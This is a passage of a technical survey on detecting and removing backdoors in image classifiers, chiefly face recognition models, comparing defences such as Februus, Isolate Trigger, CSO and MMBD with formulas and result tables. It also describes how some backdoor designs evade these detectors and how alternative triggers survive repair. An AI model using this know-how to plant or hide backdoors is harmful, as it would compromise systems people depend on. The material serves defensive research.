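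$$H=\max\Big(0,\sum_i \alpha_i a_i\Big), \qquad \alpha_i=\frac1Z\sum_{k,l}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial a_i^{kl}}.$$

The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much a small increase at one position in the feature map changes the score, averaged over the map's $Z$ positions. Februus cuts out the hottest region, and a generative network trained on unlabelled images fills the hole to match the rest of the picture. Doan and colleagues made the cut as large as they could while losing less than 2% of accuracy.

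Februus stopped ordinary face backdoors in a sixteen-layer VGG network that recognised 170 people. The triggers included a flag on a shirt and a tattoo on the face. The attack success rate fell from 100% to zero, and accuracy on cleaned images was 91.78%, almost the same as before.

In the source-specific test, Doan and colleagues designed the trigger to work only on photographs of 50 of the 170 people. It worked on 97.95% of those photographs and up to 17.7% of the others, so it was not fully source-specific. Februus reduced the attack success rate to 15.24%. After cleaning, the model correctly identified 83.61% of the triggered photographs, compared with more than 91% for the other triggers. Removing more of each image would have blocked more attacks but lowered accuracy.

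Februus also removes the hottest region of every clean photograph, which is presumably part of the face, yet accuracy fell by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A face evidently contains enough information for the model to recognise it with a small piece missing.

The risk grows when the model's output depends on the trigger and the whole face together. If sunglasses make the model return "A" only when B wears them, the heat map may cover B's nose and jaw as well as the sunglasses. Cutting out the whole area would stop the backdoor, but it would also remove what identifies B. The generative network could fill the gap with a plausible face, but it has no information that the face should be B's. Doan and colleagues tried larger triggers on traffic signs. Accuracy began to fall when the trigger covered more than 14% of the image and dropped to 80.61% when it covered a quarter.

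A heat map can also fail to highlight the trigger. Ma and colleagues found that with HCB, the maps looked similar whether or not the trigger was present, so Februus would cut out much the same region in both cases.

Februus did worse on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs than on faces. When Wang, Gao and colleagues tried it on ordinary source-specific backdoors, it repaired 60.8% of triggered CIFAR-10 images and 57.2% of triggered traffic signs. The closest comparable figure for the face model is 83.61%. Wang, Gao and colleagues used a single source class, while Doan and colleagues used 50 people, and a narrower condition probably ties the trigger more closely to the source's features. That would explain the difference better than image size, because Februus did better on the larger face images.

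### Detection results since 2024

Most recent tests of defences against these backdoors don't use faces. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) searches for triggers using images from one source class at a time, and needs only the model's outputs. It separated clean from backdoored models perfectly on digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs when the trigger sent each class to a different target. Such backdoors are easier to detect than one that works on only one person, because the defender can start from any class and still find a working trigger.

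Other methods use more than the final activations. *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measures at each layer how close an image is to the class the model finally predicts. A triggered photograph of B should start out near other photographs of B and move towards A only in later layers. In tests against attacks that combined source-specific triggers with further disguises, on datasets including a 100-class version of ImageNet, over 90% of the images it flagged were poisoned.

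In *LFPD*, Guo, Demontis and colleagues (2024) compare the training images themselves, because poisoned images share a visible trigger even when their activations look normal. On CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 192 by 192 pixels, their method found every image poisoned by a source-specific attack and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the clean ones. They chose each defence's threshold using the correct answers, which a real defender wouldn't have. The comparison might also be harder with faces, because cropped portraits all have eyes and a mouth in similar places.

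The vision-language detector of Wahida and colleagues comes closer to the face case, because in their attacks particular people impersonate particular others, such as George W. Bush passing as Tiger Woods. But the detector only checks each picture for something suspicious, so its success doesn't depend on whether the trigger would work on anyone else. Sun and colleagues address the problem more directly, reporting that Isolate Trigger can detect backdoors in face recognition even when the trigger overlaps with source features.

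## Isolate Trigger: a defence built on the claim that class features hide triggers

Sun and colleagues posted the first version of *Isolate Trigger* in August 2025 and have since changed its title. That version contains a theory of why older defences produce faces instead of triggers, and a defence based on that theory. In their tests on face models, the defence did very well against two attacks: CASSOCK, whose trigger lies over class features, and HCB, which exploits ordinary features such as a smile. The theory still needs separate evidence, because a defence can work for reasons other than the ones its designers give.

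### Two kinds of priority

Sun and colleagues argue that older defences rely on properties a trigger doesn't need to have. Attackers used to plant one small trigger, away from the features that identify a class, because this made training easy. Defences came to depend on these habits, so an attacker can defeat them by using a large trigger, several triggers, or one that lies on the face. But an attacker still needs a trigger that changes the model's answer, so they want a defence to look only for that.

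To explain why a defence might draw a face, Isolate Trigger distinguishes two properties of a feature. Response priority is how readily and how early the model detects the feature. Processing priority is how much the feature counts towards the final answer. In the paper's example, a model is given an image of Leonardo DiCaprio with the trigger. It supposedly detects his face first and the trigger second, but the trigger then outweighs the face and the model outputs "Hugh Jackman". On this account, the trigger has lower response priority than the face but higher processing priority.

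Isolate Trigger argues that trigger inversion builds its pattern according to response priority and uses processing priority only to check the result. A defender who searches for a pattern that makes the model output "Jackman" will therefore mostly find Jackman's own features, because the model responds to those most readily.

Sun and colleagues infer these priorities from how defences behave rather than measuring them directly. The order is also hard to take literally, because each layer of a VGG-16 processes the whole image at once. "Early" presumably means something like "strongly", which researchers could measure. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) show one way to do this in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*. Vision transformers split an image into patches and exchange information between them. At each layer, the researchers computed the average difference between the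 activations of triggered and clean images. Adding this difference to the activations of clean images at a suitable layer sent 93.7% of the images to the target class on average. Removing that difference's direction from the model's weights cut the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%.

They could also see at which layer the trigger began to affect the part of the network that produces the answer. A similar test on a face model could show whether the trigger or the features that identify a person have the stronger effect at each layer. It would require the true trigger, which researchers have when they plant the backdoor themselves.

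The faces also have a simpler explanation, which doesn't need priorities. Neural Cleanse returns the smallest pattern that works, and a piece of Jackman's face may be smaller than the trigger. This fits the 2019 PubFig test, in which Wang and colleagues recovered a small square in the correct corner. Sun and colleagues would probably reply that their theory predicts more trouble when the trigger overlaps with the face. They could have tested that by planting the same square in the corner of one model's images and on the face in another's, but they report no such comparison.

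### Training time as a sign of priority

The theory also links response priority to training time. Sun and colleagues point out that a model needs many epochs (passes through the training data) to learn to recognise people, while an attacker can add a backdoor afterwards with a little fine-tuning. They conclude that class features have a higher response priority than triggers, and triggers a higher one than meaningless noise, and their defence depends on this ranking.

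Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) also found that backdoors take less training, but they interpret this differently. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, they poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images with each of nine attacks and tracked how well the network fitted clean and poisoned images. The network learned the poisoned images much faster with all nine attacks, and with six of them the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs.

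Li and colleagues attribute this to the trigger being an easy clue, since every poisoned image contains the same direct link to the target, while some clean images are hard to classify. They also found that the network learned the more successful attacks faster. If response priority rose with the number of epochs a feature needs, the most effective triggers would get the weakest response, which seems backwards. Tang and colleagues' experiment with triggers on random images, described earlier, also suggests that a model can respond very strongly to an ordinary trigger.

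Li and colleagues mixed clean and poisoned images from the start of training, whereas Sun and colleagues consider a backdoor added to a finished model, whose class features have already been trained for a long time. Backdoors are generally easy to learn, but Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) found in *FLARE* that this is often not true of backdoors that send each class to a different target, or of those designed to cause any wrong answer rather than a particular one. A source-specific backdoor may also take longer to learn, because the model has to recognise the person as well as the trigger.

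So the number of epochs alone doesn't show which feature a search will recover. A fairer test would add the same trigger early in one model's training and late in another's, then compare what Neural Cleanse reconstructs for each.

### Moving away from a class

The first part of the defence, Steps, takes a photograph of B and looks for a change that makes the model stop classifying it as B, without specifying a new class. If the model keeps classifying the changed photographs as A, then A may be the target of a backdoor. Neural Cleanse instead runs a separate search for every possible target.

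In the usual notation, this is an untargeted search for a change $\delta$ to an image $x$ with original label $l_o$:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \ell\big(l_o, f(x+\delta)\big).$$

Sun and colleagues do this indirectly, by training a generator to produce a pattern that makes the model more confident in the original label and then subtracting that pattern from the photograph. For very small changes, this is equivalent to moving directly away from the original label, but for large changes it may not be.

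For each clean photograph that the model classifies correctly, Steps records the label after the change. It then counts how often the label changes from each person to each other person, uses k-means to divide those counts into a high group and a low group, and treats the labels in the high group as suspects. Steps is named after the number of optimisation rounds needed to change the label, which it uses instead of mask size to measure how close two classes are.

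The search does not optimise for the label Jackman, so nothing in it should directly favour his features. But it does optimise against the label DiCaprio, and the quickest way to do that may be to cover or distort DiCaprio's features. Steps may therefore replace interference from the target's features with interference from the source's. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some class features remain in the patterns Steps produces for traffic signs and faces.

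Lookalikes are another difficulty, because if B closely resembles C, even a clean model may well classify a photograph of B as C once the photograph has lost some of B's features. As in Activation Clustering, k-means also returns two groups whether or not one class stands out. The published algorithm therefore names a suspect for every source class and has no step for declaring a model clean. Sun and colleagues' backdoored models classified photographs as the target much more often than as other classes, and the gap exceeded 20 percentage points by the end of the search. A defender could use this gap to set a threshold, but would first need to know how large it gets in clean models.

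### Whether photographs drift towards the target

Steps works only if a photograph that moves away from its own class tends to end up in the target class, and the evidence on this is mixed.

Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, ran untargeted searches on CIFAR-10 models. In clean models, the wrong answers were spread evenly over the other classes. In backdoored models, more than 40% of the altered images were classified as the target class, and these images produced activations similar to those of triggered images. They suggest that the search finds and uses the internal units the backdoor relies on.

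They also prove a version of this for a linear classifier whose trigger is a fixed pattern $P$ added to the image. If $r$ is the change found by the search and $r_P$ is the part of it that lies in the direction of the trigger, then

$$\frac{|r_P|}{|r|} \;\ge\; \frac{aq}{\sqrt{a^2q^2+(q+c)^2}}, \qquad a=\sqrt2-1,\quad q=\ell|P|^2,\quad c=\frac{\sqrt2\,K}{e^{\tau}+K}.$$

Here $\ell$ is a positive constant (not the loss function), $K$ is the number of classes, and $\tau$ is the margin by which the classifier separates its training images. When the margin is very large, $c$ is close to zero and the bound approaches 0.38. The change must then point noticeably towards the trigger, though most of it can still lie in other directions.

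The guarantee gets weaker as the number of classes grows. With $q=1$ and $\tau=5$, for example, the bound is 0.36 for 10 classes and 0.26 for 100. A face model is far from linear, so these numbers don't apply to it directly, but experiments show a similar decline. On CIFAR-10, Karayalçin and colleagues got results broadly in line with the earlier ones. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, about 5% or less of the altered images were classified as the target for most attacks. For a trigger blended into the whole image, 0.2% were, below the 1% expected by chance. Even when about 5% were classified as the target, just as many were assigned to some other classes.

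Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, found that even on CIFAR-10, the backdoor's target class was among the least common wrong answers. With the image-warping backdoor WaNet, only 1.03% of the altered images were classified as the target. They explain that an untargeted search crosses the nearest class boundary, which for most images isn't the boundary with the target class. It's unclear why their CIFAR-10 results differ so much from those of Mu and colleagues.

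Sun and colleagues' face model has 83 classes, which makes CIFAR-100 the closer comparison and the success of Steps on faces surprising. The size of the allowed changes may explain this success. Karayalçin and colleagues let each pixel change by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, which is too little to draw a coloured square, but the unconstrained form of Steps has no such limit. Steps may therefore work because it can draw visible triggers, whether or not the model picks up faces before triggers.

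### Keeping the middle of the sensitivity map

Steps can indicate a target class, but its patterns are too imprecise for a good repair. The second part of the defence, Differential-Middle-Slice, restricts where the pattern can go. It needs a second model, $f_s$, which the defender trains on their own clean images.

The method changes a photograph $x$ at location $i$ to get $x_i$, and measures how much the output of each model moves. It then subtracts the clean model's sensitivity from the suspect model's:

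$$D_i=\lVert f(x)-f(x_i)\rVert_2-\lVert f_s(x)-f_s(x_i)\rVert_2, \qquad
E_i=\begin{cases}D_i & \text{if } r_1<D_i<r_2,\\ \text{almost } 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The resulting mask $E$ multiplies the pattern from Steps, so the search can place a pattern only where the mask is well above zero. In an invented example, changing an eye moves the suspect model's output by 0.90 and the clean model's by 0.50, a difference of 0.40. Changing the place where the trigger goes moves them by 0.25 and 0.02, a difference of 0.23, and changing the background moves them by 0.03 and 0.02, a difference of 0.01. If $r_1$ is 0.1 and $r_2$ is 0.3, only the trigger's location stays in the mask.

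The band needs an upper limit because the two models will not respond to faces identically. If they did, the difference at the eye would be zero and the trigger would have the largest difference, so there would be no reason to keep the middle. The band therefore has to separate the trigger from any facial features left after subtraction. Sun and colleagues choose the middle slice that differs most from the one above it, but they don't give the values of $r_1$ and $r_2$ or show how much the results depend on them.

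A good clean model is hard to get for faces. The PubFig training set has 11,070 photographs of 83 people, or about 133 each, and under the threat model the defender has only a small number of clean samples. Training a network with over 122 million parameters on a few photographs per person would probably produce a poor recogniser. Its sensitivity map could differ from the suspect model's across the whole face, and subtracting it would leave many facial features in place. A defender with enough photographs to train a good clean model could use it instead of the suspect model. Sun and colleagues don't report how many photographs they used for the clean model or how accurate it was.

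The measurement also uses photographs without the trigger. If the backdoor responds only to the complete pattern, changing one small location may have little effect on the output, and the trigger's location could be hard to distinguish from the background. This doesn't seem to have happened in the published examples, where the slice identified useful regions even for a wave pattern covering the whole image, although it also kept some class features.

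### The test on 83 faces

The face tests used a VGG-16 and images of 224 by 224 pixels. Before any repair, both backdoors worked on 100% of triggered images. Clean accuracy was 98.61% with CASSOCK and 99.86% with HCB.

Neither attack closely matches the original version. For HCB, Sun and colleagues used only a smile as the trigger, whereas Ma and colleagues combined the smile with a separate trigger. The simpler version lacks the condition that makes HCB hard for older defences, because one planted change works on everybody. Its high clean accuracy is also puzzling, because public figures smile in many photographs and a backdoor that responded to every smile would misidentify them. Either few of the clean test images contained smiles, or the model could distinguish the trigger's smiles from natural ones.

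Wang, Gao and colleagues tested a pairwise version of Neural Cleanse on several variants of CASSOCK, using CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. They detected 22% to 25% of the models when the trigger was a partly transparent square, and none when it was made from the target class's own features. Sun and colleagues' version of CASSOCK for faces used a coloured square laid over the face, so it tests overlap in the image more than similarity to the target class.

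The paper compares Isolate Trigger with three other inversion methods. GangSweep trains a generative network to produce triggers and looks for ones that shift the model's activations far and consistently. MESA is designed to recover the whole range of patterns that activate a backdoor, because a single pattern may not represent it well. The third method is Neural Cleanse with an improved optimiser. The table also includes two backdoors for traffic signs, a small square and a wave pattern over the whole image. Each cell gives accuracy over all classes, followed by the true positive rate (the share of backdoored classes that the method found).

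| Test | GangSweep | Neural Cleanse | MESA | Steps alone | Steps with slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, square | 0.96 / 0.80 | 0.95 / 0.70 | 0.86 / 0.19 | 0.96 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.98 |
| Signs, wave | 0.94 / 0.81 | 0.95 / 0.10 | 0.78 / 0.19 | 0.95 / 0.85 | 0.97 / 0.83 |
| Faces, CASSOCK | 0.94 / 0.56 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.61 / 0.50 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Faces, HCB | 0.97 / 0.62 | 0.95 / 0.72 | 0.54 / 0.60 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 |

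The full method has its best results on faces, but the table gives little support to the claim that faces and large images defeat older defences. Neural Cleanse found CASSOCK's target 95% of the time on faces, but an ordinary square's target only 70% of the time on tiny traffic signs. Its worst results by far were with the wave, on signs and on handwritten digits, where its true positive rate was 0.11. The wave breaks the assumption that triggers are small, which has nothing to do with class features. MESA also did better on faces than on signs. Only GangSweep did clearly worse on faces, but the attacks differed too, so that result doesn't isolate the effect of the images.

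The slice added almost nothing to detection on faces, because Steps alone was already close to perfect. It helped most with the square on traffic signs, where it raised the true positive rate from 0.83 to 0.98. The slice is the part of the defence that most directly separates triggers from class features, yet it helped least on faces, where class features should cause the most trouble according to the theory.

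Accuracy is a weak measure here because, if one class in 83 is the target, a method that never raises an alarm scores 0.988. An accuracy of 0.95 means about four wrong decisions per model, and 0.99 means about one. Sun and colleagues therefore put more weight on the true positive rate and consider a missed backdoor much worse than a false alarm. They don't report how many models or training runs the averages cover, so it's hard to know how much the results would vary with other people as targets.

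A harder test used one face model with four kinds of trigger, and some of its backdoors worked only on certain people. The full method still had an accuracy of 0.988 and found 89.4% of the backdoored classes.

### Speed

On one ordinary graphics card, Steps took 0.53 seconds per face photograph, GangSweep 57, Neural Cleanse 250 and MESA 3,321. Steps was about 470 times as fast as Neural Cleanse. Searching once instead of once per class can explain at most a factor of 83 of that speedup, so each search must also have been faster.

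The slice took 541 seconds per photograph, more than twice as long as Neural Cleanse. Sun and colleagues therefore use Steps first to find suspicious classes, then apply the slice only to photographs from those classes. Running the slice on 100 photographs would still take about 15 hours.

The slice slows down because it measures sensitivity across the whole image, not because it searches class by class as Neural Cleanse does. Between traffic signs and faces, the number of pixels rises 49-fold and the time the slice takes rises about 24-fold. Larger photographs would therefore add a lot to the time for each slice, but a model that recognises thousands of people would add little.

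### A natural backdoor in a clean face model

Sun and colleagues also ran the defence on clean models, in which nobody had planted a backdoor. In the PubFig model, it produced a pattern that sent 90.48% of images to class 61. The corresponding figures were 81.42% for digits and 73.66% for traffic signs. The researchers call these patterns natural backdoors and present them as a useful discovery, since retraining cut the face pattern's success rate to 0.17%.

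A buyer who wants to know whether a supplier has tampered with the model would get a false alarm, though it is still useful to know that the model can easily mistake other people for person 61. Sun and colleagues don't offer a way to tell a natural backdoor from a planted one, or report how often their defence raises an alarm on clean models. One clean model per dataset would be too few to estimate that rate anyway.

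No natural patch exceeded 80% in round 11 of TrojAI, but a cut-off at that level would wrongly flag the PubFig pattern, at 90.48%, as a planted trigger. The comparison is loose because the TrojAI patches were small and Sun and colleagues don't give the size of their pattern.

The 0.17% success rate on the repaired clean model applies only to the pattern used in the retraining. A new search might find another pattern that works, as happened when Liu and colleagues retrained clean CIFAR-10 models.

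### How closely the recovered trigger has to match

Sun and colleagues argue that researchers have undervalued accurate reconstruction. They measured two things. The first is how often images are misclassified when they contain the recovered trigger. The second is the average pixel difference between the recovered and original triggers, where lower is better:

$$\text{average pixel difference}=\frac1N\sum\lVert T_{\text{orig}}-T_{\text{rev}}\rVert.$$

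| Method | Misclassification, CASSOCK | Misclassification, HCB | Pixel difference, CASSOCK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GangSweep | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.5585 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.1534 |
| MESA | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.4994 |
| Steps with slice | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.0708 |

Neural Cleanse's pattern for CASSOCK worked as well as the new method's, although it was about twice as far from the true trigger and looked more like a face in the published pictures. Sun and colleagues have evidence that Neural Cleanse draws facial features on this model, but those features didn't stop it from finding the right class, so a defence can draw the wrong pattern without missing the backdoor.

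Both measures have weaknesses. As defined, the first counts any wrong answer, so a pattern that covers the face could score well without activating the backdoor. A nearly empty pattern can score well on the second. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the average covers the whole image, a blank reconstruction of a square filling 5% of the picture would score at most 0.05, better than the winning 0.0708. The published pictures do show that the new method recovered a recognisable trigger.

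To repair a model, Sun and colleagues add the recovered trigger to clean images, keep the correct labels and retrain. This cut the success rate of CASSOCK from 100% to 0.22% and of HCB from 100% to 1.78%, while clean accuracy hardly changed. They did not repeat the repair with the triggers recovered by the other three methods, so they can't show that the closer match made the difference. They also mention that retraining with randomly generated images as triggers brings attack success below 30% once the defender knows the target class. Much of the improvement may therefore come from knowing the class.

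The paper's main evidence is a correlation. Across six combinations of dataset and attack, a smaller pixel difference always went with lower attack success after repair. But the two worst cases are both wave patterns that cover the whole image. A trigger that large leaves more pixels to get wrong and may also be harder to unlearn, however well it is reconstructed. In the other four cases, attack success after repair was between 0.04% and 0.22%, so the differences hardly matter. A better experiment would repair the same backdoored model several times, using reconstructions of varying quality.

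Earlier results show that a recovered trigger can help repair a model even if it matches the real trigger poorly. Retraining with the recovered trigger largely repaired Wang and colleagues' Trojan Square model, although that trigger lay in the wrong part of the image. Mu and colleagues retrain the model without reconstructing a trigger. They use correctly labelled images from their untargeted search, and report that this removes backdoors planted by five attacks.

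Knowing the exact trigger may also not be enough to remove a backdoor. Abad, Franch and colleagues retrained backdoored models using the attacker's own trigger, which a defender would normally have to reconstruct. For most attacks, that trigger's success rate fell to about the level of random guessing. They then searched for other input changes that made the model choose the target and pushed its activations in the same direction as the original trigger had. Many of these alternative triggers still worked.

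They found the same after two repair methods that don't rely on a reconstructed trigger. On CIFAR-10, BAN cut the original trigger's success rate to between 8% and 21%, but alternative triggers succeeded 74% to 87% of the time. After Neural Attention Distillation, which uses a clean teacher network to correct the model, the original trigger succeeded 7% to 10% of the time and the alternatives 63% to 85%. A low success rate for the known trigger, which Sun and colleagues report, therefore doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone.

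These alternative triggers are less practical than a sticker or a pair of sunglasses, because the attacker needs full access to the model to compute a new one for each image. Some may be ordinary adversarial examples. The search could change each pixel by up to 32 of 255 brightness levels, and targeted changes of that size often fool models that never had a backdoor. Requiring the activations to move in the trigger's direction makes this explanation less likely, but running the same search on clean models would be a better check. The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, with images of at most 64 by 64 pixels, so it isn't yet clear how many alternative triggers would survive the repair of a face model.

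## Class subspace orthogonalization: removing class features from the search

Class subspace orthogonalization (CSO) limits the activations a recovered pattern can produce inside the model, whereas Isolate Trigger limits where in the picture the pattern can go. When a defender searches for a trigger that makes the model output "A", CSO penalises candidates whose activations resemble those of ordinary photographs of A. Yang and colleagues released the method in December 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

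EX-RAY also separates triggers from class features, but it can only filter what another scanner has found. CSO changes the search itself, so it can also find backdoors that the original search would have missed. It is also a fairly direct test of whether class features cause detection errors, because if they do, suppressing them should improve detection.

### Earlier ways of dividing the activations

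Several earlier defences also try to separate a backdoor's activations from the rest. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) introduced FeatureRE, which looks for a small group of activations that determines the model's answer whatever the other activations are. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) extended this idea to triggers, such as colour filters and warps, that are small only in some transformed version of the image.

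*Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the clean images instead. Its method, BTI-DBF, first learns which activations the model needs to classify those images, then looks for a trigger that mainly changes the other activations. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) slightly alters the model's weights so that the model misclassifies clean images, and uses a mask over the activations to expose the backdoor's contribution to those errors. If the wrong answers concentrate on one class, that class is probably the target.

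BTI-DBF and BAN both learn a single mask for all classes, which is a problem when different features identify different people. Suppose a beard identifies person C but is irrelevant to person A. A mask that keeps everybody recognisable has to include the beard, and with thousands of people such a mask may leave few activations for a trigger. If the planted trigger for A is a false beard, the mask will also include it as an ordinary feature, because a beard identifies C.

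Xu, Liu and colleagues found a related fault in BTI-DBF. Its formula doesn't limit the size of the mask, so the mask can grow until it includes almost everything. On a CIFAR-10 model with a small patch as its trigger, the mask's values summed to 98% of the maximum. BTI-DBF detected only 5 of 20 models with this kind of backdoor. A penalty on the mask's size reduced the total to 28% of the maximum, and the corrected method detected 18 of the 20.

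### The argument for a linear classifier

Yang and colleagues derive CSO for a linear classifier, which gives each class $k$ a weight vector $w_k$ and scores an image $x$ by the product $w_k^\top x$. The class with the highest score wins. They assume that training builds each weight vector by adding up positive multiples of that class's own training images $x_i^{(k)}$. The target class $t$ also receives a multiple of a triggered image $b$:

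$$w_k=\sum_i \gamma_i^{(k)}x_i^{(k)} \;\;(k\neq t), \qquad w_t=\sum_i \gamma_i^{(t)}x_i^{(t)}+\alpha b, \qquad \gamma_i\ge 0,\ \alpha>0.$$

A simple detector finds the input $u$ that gives each class its highest possible score and flags a class whose score is unusually high. The input must have length 1, since otherwise the score could grow without limit. The best input then points in the same direction as the weight vector, so the score is the length of that vector:

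$$l_k=\max_{\lVert u\rVert=1} w_k^\top u=\lVert w_k\rVert.$$

CSO adds the condition that $u$ must be at right angles to every clean image of the class:

$$l_k^{\perp}=\max_{u}\; w_k^\top u \qquad \text{subject to}\quad \lVert u\rVert=1,\quad u^\top x_i^{(k)}=0 \ \text{ for all } i.$$

The weight vector of an ordinary class is a sum of those clean images, so every allowed input scores zero for that class. The target's weight vector also contains $\alpha b$, so its new score is the length of the part of $\alpha b$ that is orthogonal to the target's clean images.

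For example, let $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ be unit vectors at right angles. A clean class with very distinctive features has weights $5e_1$. The target class has weights $3e_2+2e_3$, where $3e_2$ comes from its ordinary features and $2e_3$ from the trigger. The plain scores are 5 for the clean class and $\sqrt{3^2+2^2}\approx 3.6$ for the target, so the detector misses the target. CSO removes $e_1$ from the search for the clean class, which reduces its score to 0, and $e_2$ from the search for the target, which leaves a score of 2 from $e_3$.

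The trigger may also resemble the target's own features. If it still has length 2 but a cosine of 0.8 with $e_2$, it contributes $1.6e_2+1.2e_3$, and CSO removes the $1.6e_2$ term.

| Trigger's contribution | Target's plain score | Target's score under CSO | Clean class, plain / CSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2e_3$ | 3.6 | 2 | 5 / 0 |
| $1.6e_2+1.2e_3$ | 4.8 | 1.2 | 5 / 0 |
| $2e_2$ | 5 | 0 | 5 / 0 |

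The plain score rises as the trigger becomes more similar to the target's features, because the two contributions add up. The CSO score falls, and if the trigger lies wholly along $e_2$, there is nothing left for CSO to detect.

The assumption about the weights is an idealisation. Yang and colleagues say it holds for the multi-class perceptron, but the usual version also subtracts each misclassified image from the weights of the class to which it was wrongly assigned. An ordinary class's weights then contain traces of other classes' images, so its CSO score can be above zero.

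The condition also requires that the class's training images leave some direction free. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values and each class has 5,000 training images, so together those images could rule out every direction. A 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph has 150,528 values, and Sun and colleagues had only about 133 photographs per person, so high resolution should make this condition easier to meet.

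### Turning the condition into a penalty

A deep network doesn't have one weight vector per class for a defender to examine this way, so Yang and colleagues replace the strict condition with a penalty on the activations. As in EX-RAY, they split the network into $f(x)=h(g(x))$, where $g(x)$ gives the activations. They use the activations at the last convolutional layer.

The defender first learns a mask $v_k$ for each class, with a value between 0 and 1 for every activation. Using a small set $D_k$ of clean images of that class, ten in most of the tests, the mask minimises

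$$\sum_{x\in D_k}\Big[\ell\big(k,\,h(v_k\odot g(x))\big)-\ell\big(k,\,h((1-v_k)\odot g(x))\big)\Big].$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry. The first term is small when the model can recognise person $k$ from the activations the mask keeps. The second term lowers the sum when the model can't recognise that person from the activations the mask removes.

The defender then searches for a trigger as usual, but adds a penalty for each candidate image $x'$ when testing class $t$:

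$$C_t(x')=\frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x\in D_t}\max\Big(0,\ \cos\big(g(x'),\,v_t\odot g(x)\big)\Big).$$

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If a candidate has cosines of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.3 with three photographs of A, the penalty replaces the negative value with zero and is (0.6 + 0.3 + 0)/3 = 0.3. Counting the negative value would reduce the penalty to 0.2, and a candidate could then offset a strong resemblance to one photograph by being unlike another. When negative values were not replaced with zero, detection of a patch backdoor on CIFAR-10 fell from 96% to 70%.

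The mask formula has no size penalty, so these masks could fill up like BTI-DBF's. Even then, the orthogonalization penalty would differ from class to class, because it compares each candidate with photographs of that class. But the masks do seem to help. When Yang and colleagues used one mask for all classes, detection of the patch backdoor fell from 96% to 88%, and detection of a version that works on fewer classes fell from 70% to 36%.

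### Adding the penalty to two detectors

In Neural Cleanse, the candidate images are the clean photographs with the current pattern pasted on. CSO adds the penalty for each of them to the usual loss, and the defender still judges each class by the size of its pixel mask. If the search pastes A's eyebrows onto every face, the eyebrows may still make the model classify the images as A, but they increase the penalty. A corner square that activates a backdoor without resembling A increases the penalty less.

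The other main detector, MMBD, doesn't reconstruct a trigger. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, start from images of random noise and change them to put one class as far ahead of the others as possible. If $z_k(x)$ is the model's raw score for class $k$, the result for class $c$ is

$$r_c=\max_x\Big[z_c(x)-\max_{k\neq c}z_k(x)\Big].$$

They expect this margin to be largest for a backdoor's target class. The trigger is much the same in every poisoned image, while ordinary class features vary, as in a "bird" class that covers many species. The model therefore overfits to the trigger, which raises the target class's score and lowers the other classes' scores.

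They also show the effect in a linear model. Suppose training puts the correct class at least $\tau$ ahead on every image. If $x$ is a clean image from the source class $s$ and $v$ is the trigger, then

$$w_s^\top x-w_t^\top x\ge\tau, \qquad w_t^\top(x+v)-w_s^\top(x+v)\ge\tau.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $w_t^\top v-w_s^\top v\ge 2\tau$. The trigger has to cancel the source class's lead and then give the target a lead, so the trigger alone must score at least $2\tau$ higher for the target than for the source.

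This argument doesn't put an upper limit on the margins of ordinary classes. If some features are nearly identical in all of a class's images, its margin may be just as large. Wang, Xiang and colleagues call this an "intrinsic" backdoor and say ruling it out is an open problem. Faces could be more prone to it than birds because all the images in a class show the same person, although pose and lighting still vary.

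To decide whether the largest margin $r_{\max}$ is suspicious, MMBD fits a distribution $H$ to the margins of the other classes and computes

$$p=1-H(r_{\max})^{K-1},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. It reports a backdoor if $p$ is below 0.05. Suppose an ordinary class would stay below the largest margin 99.9% of the time. With 10 classes, $p$ is about 0.009 and MMBD raises an alarm. With the 83 people in Sun and colleagues' face model, $p$ is about 0.08, and with 2,622 people it is about 0.93. A trigger therefore has to stand out much more in a model that recognises many people, whatever their faces look like.

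With CSO, the search maximises the margin minus a weighted penalty, and the test then uses the margin alone. Unlike plain MMBD, this version needs clean images. Once the weight was large enough, its exact value made little difference.

### Results on clean and backdoored models

Yang and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and 40 classes of TinyImageNet, whose images are 64 by 64 pixels. For each kind of backdoor, they trained ten models and scanned each five times from different random starting points, so each percentage comes from 50 scans but only ten models. A detection counts only if the method also names the right target class.

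They also made the backdoors hard to find by using about the smallest amount of poison that still gave a high attack success rate. For the patch on CIFAR-10, this was 0.1% of the training set, or about 50 images.

The table gives the share of correct verdicts. In a mixed-label backdoor, some poisoned images have wrong labels and others have right ones. The backdoor works mainly on its intended source classes and activates less often on others.

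| Models | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse with CSO | MMBD | MMBD with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, CIFAR-10 | 72% | 70% | 86% | 96% |
| Clean, traffic signs | 62% | 74% | 76% | 86% |
| Clean, TinyImageNet | 10% | 28% | 78% | 88% |
| Patch, CIFAR-10, one source class | 94% | 90% | 66% | 96% |
| The same, mixed-label | 48% | 66% | 40% | 70% |
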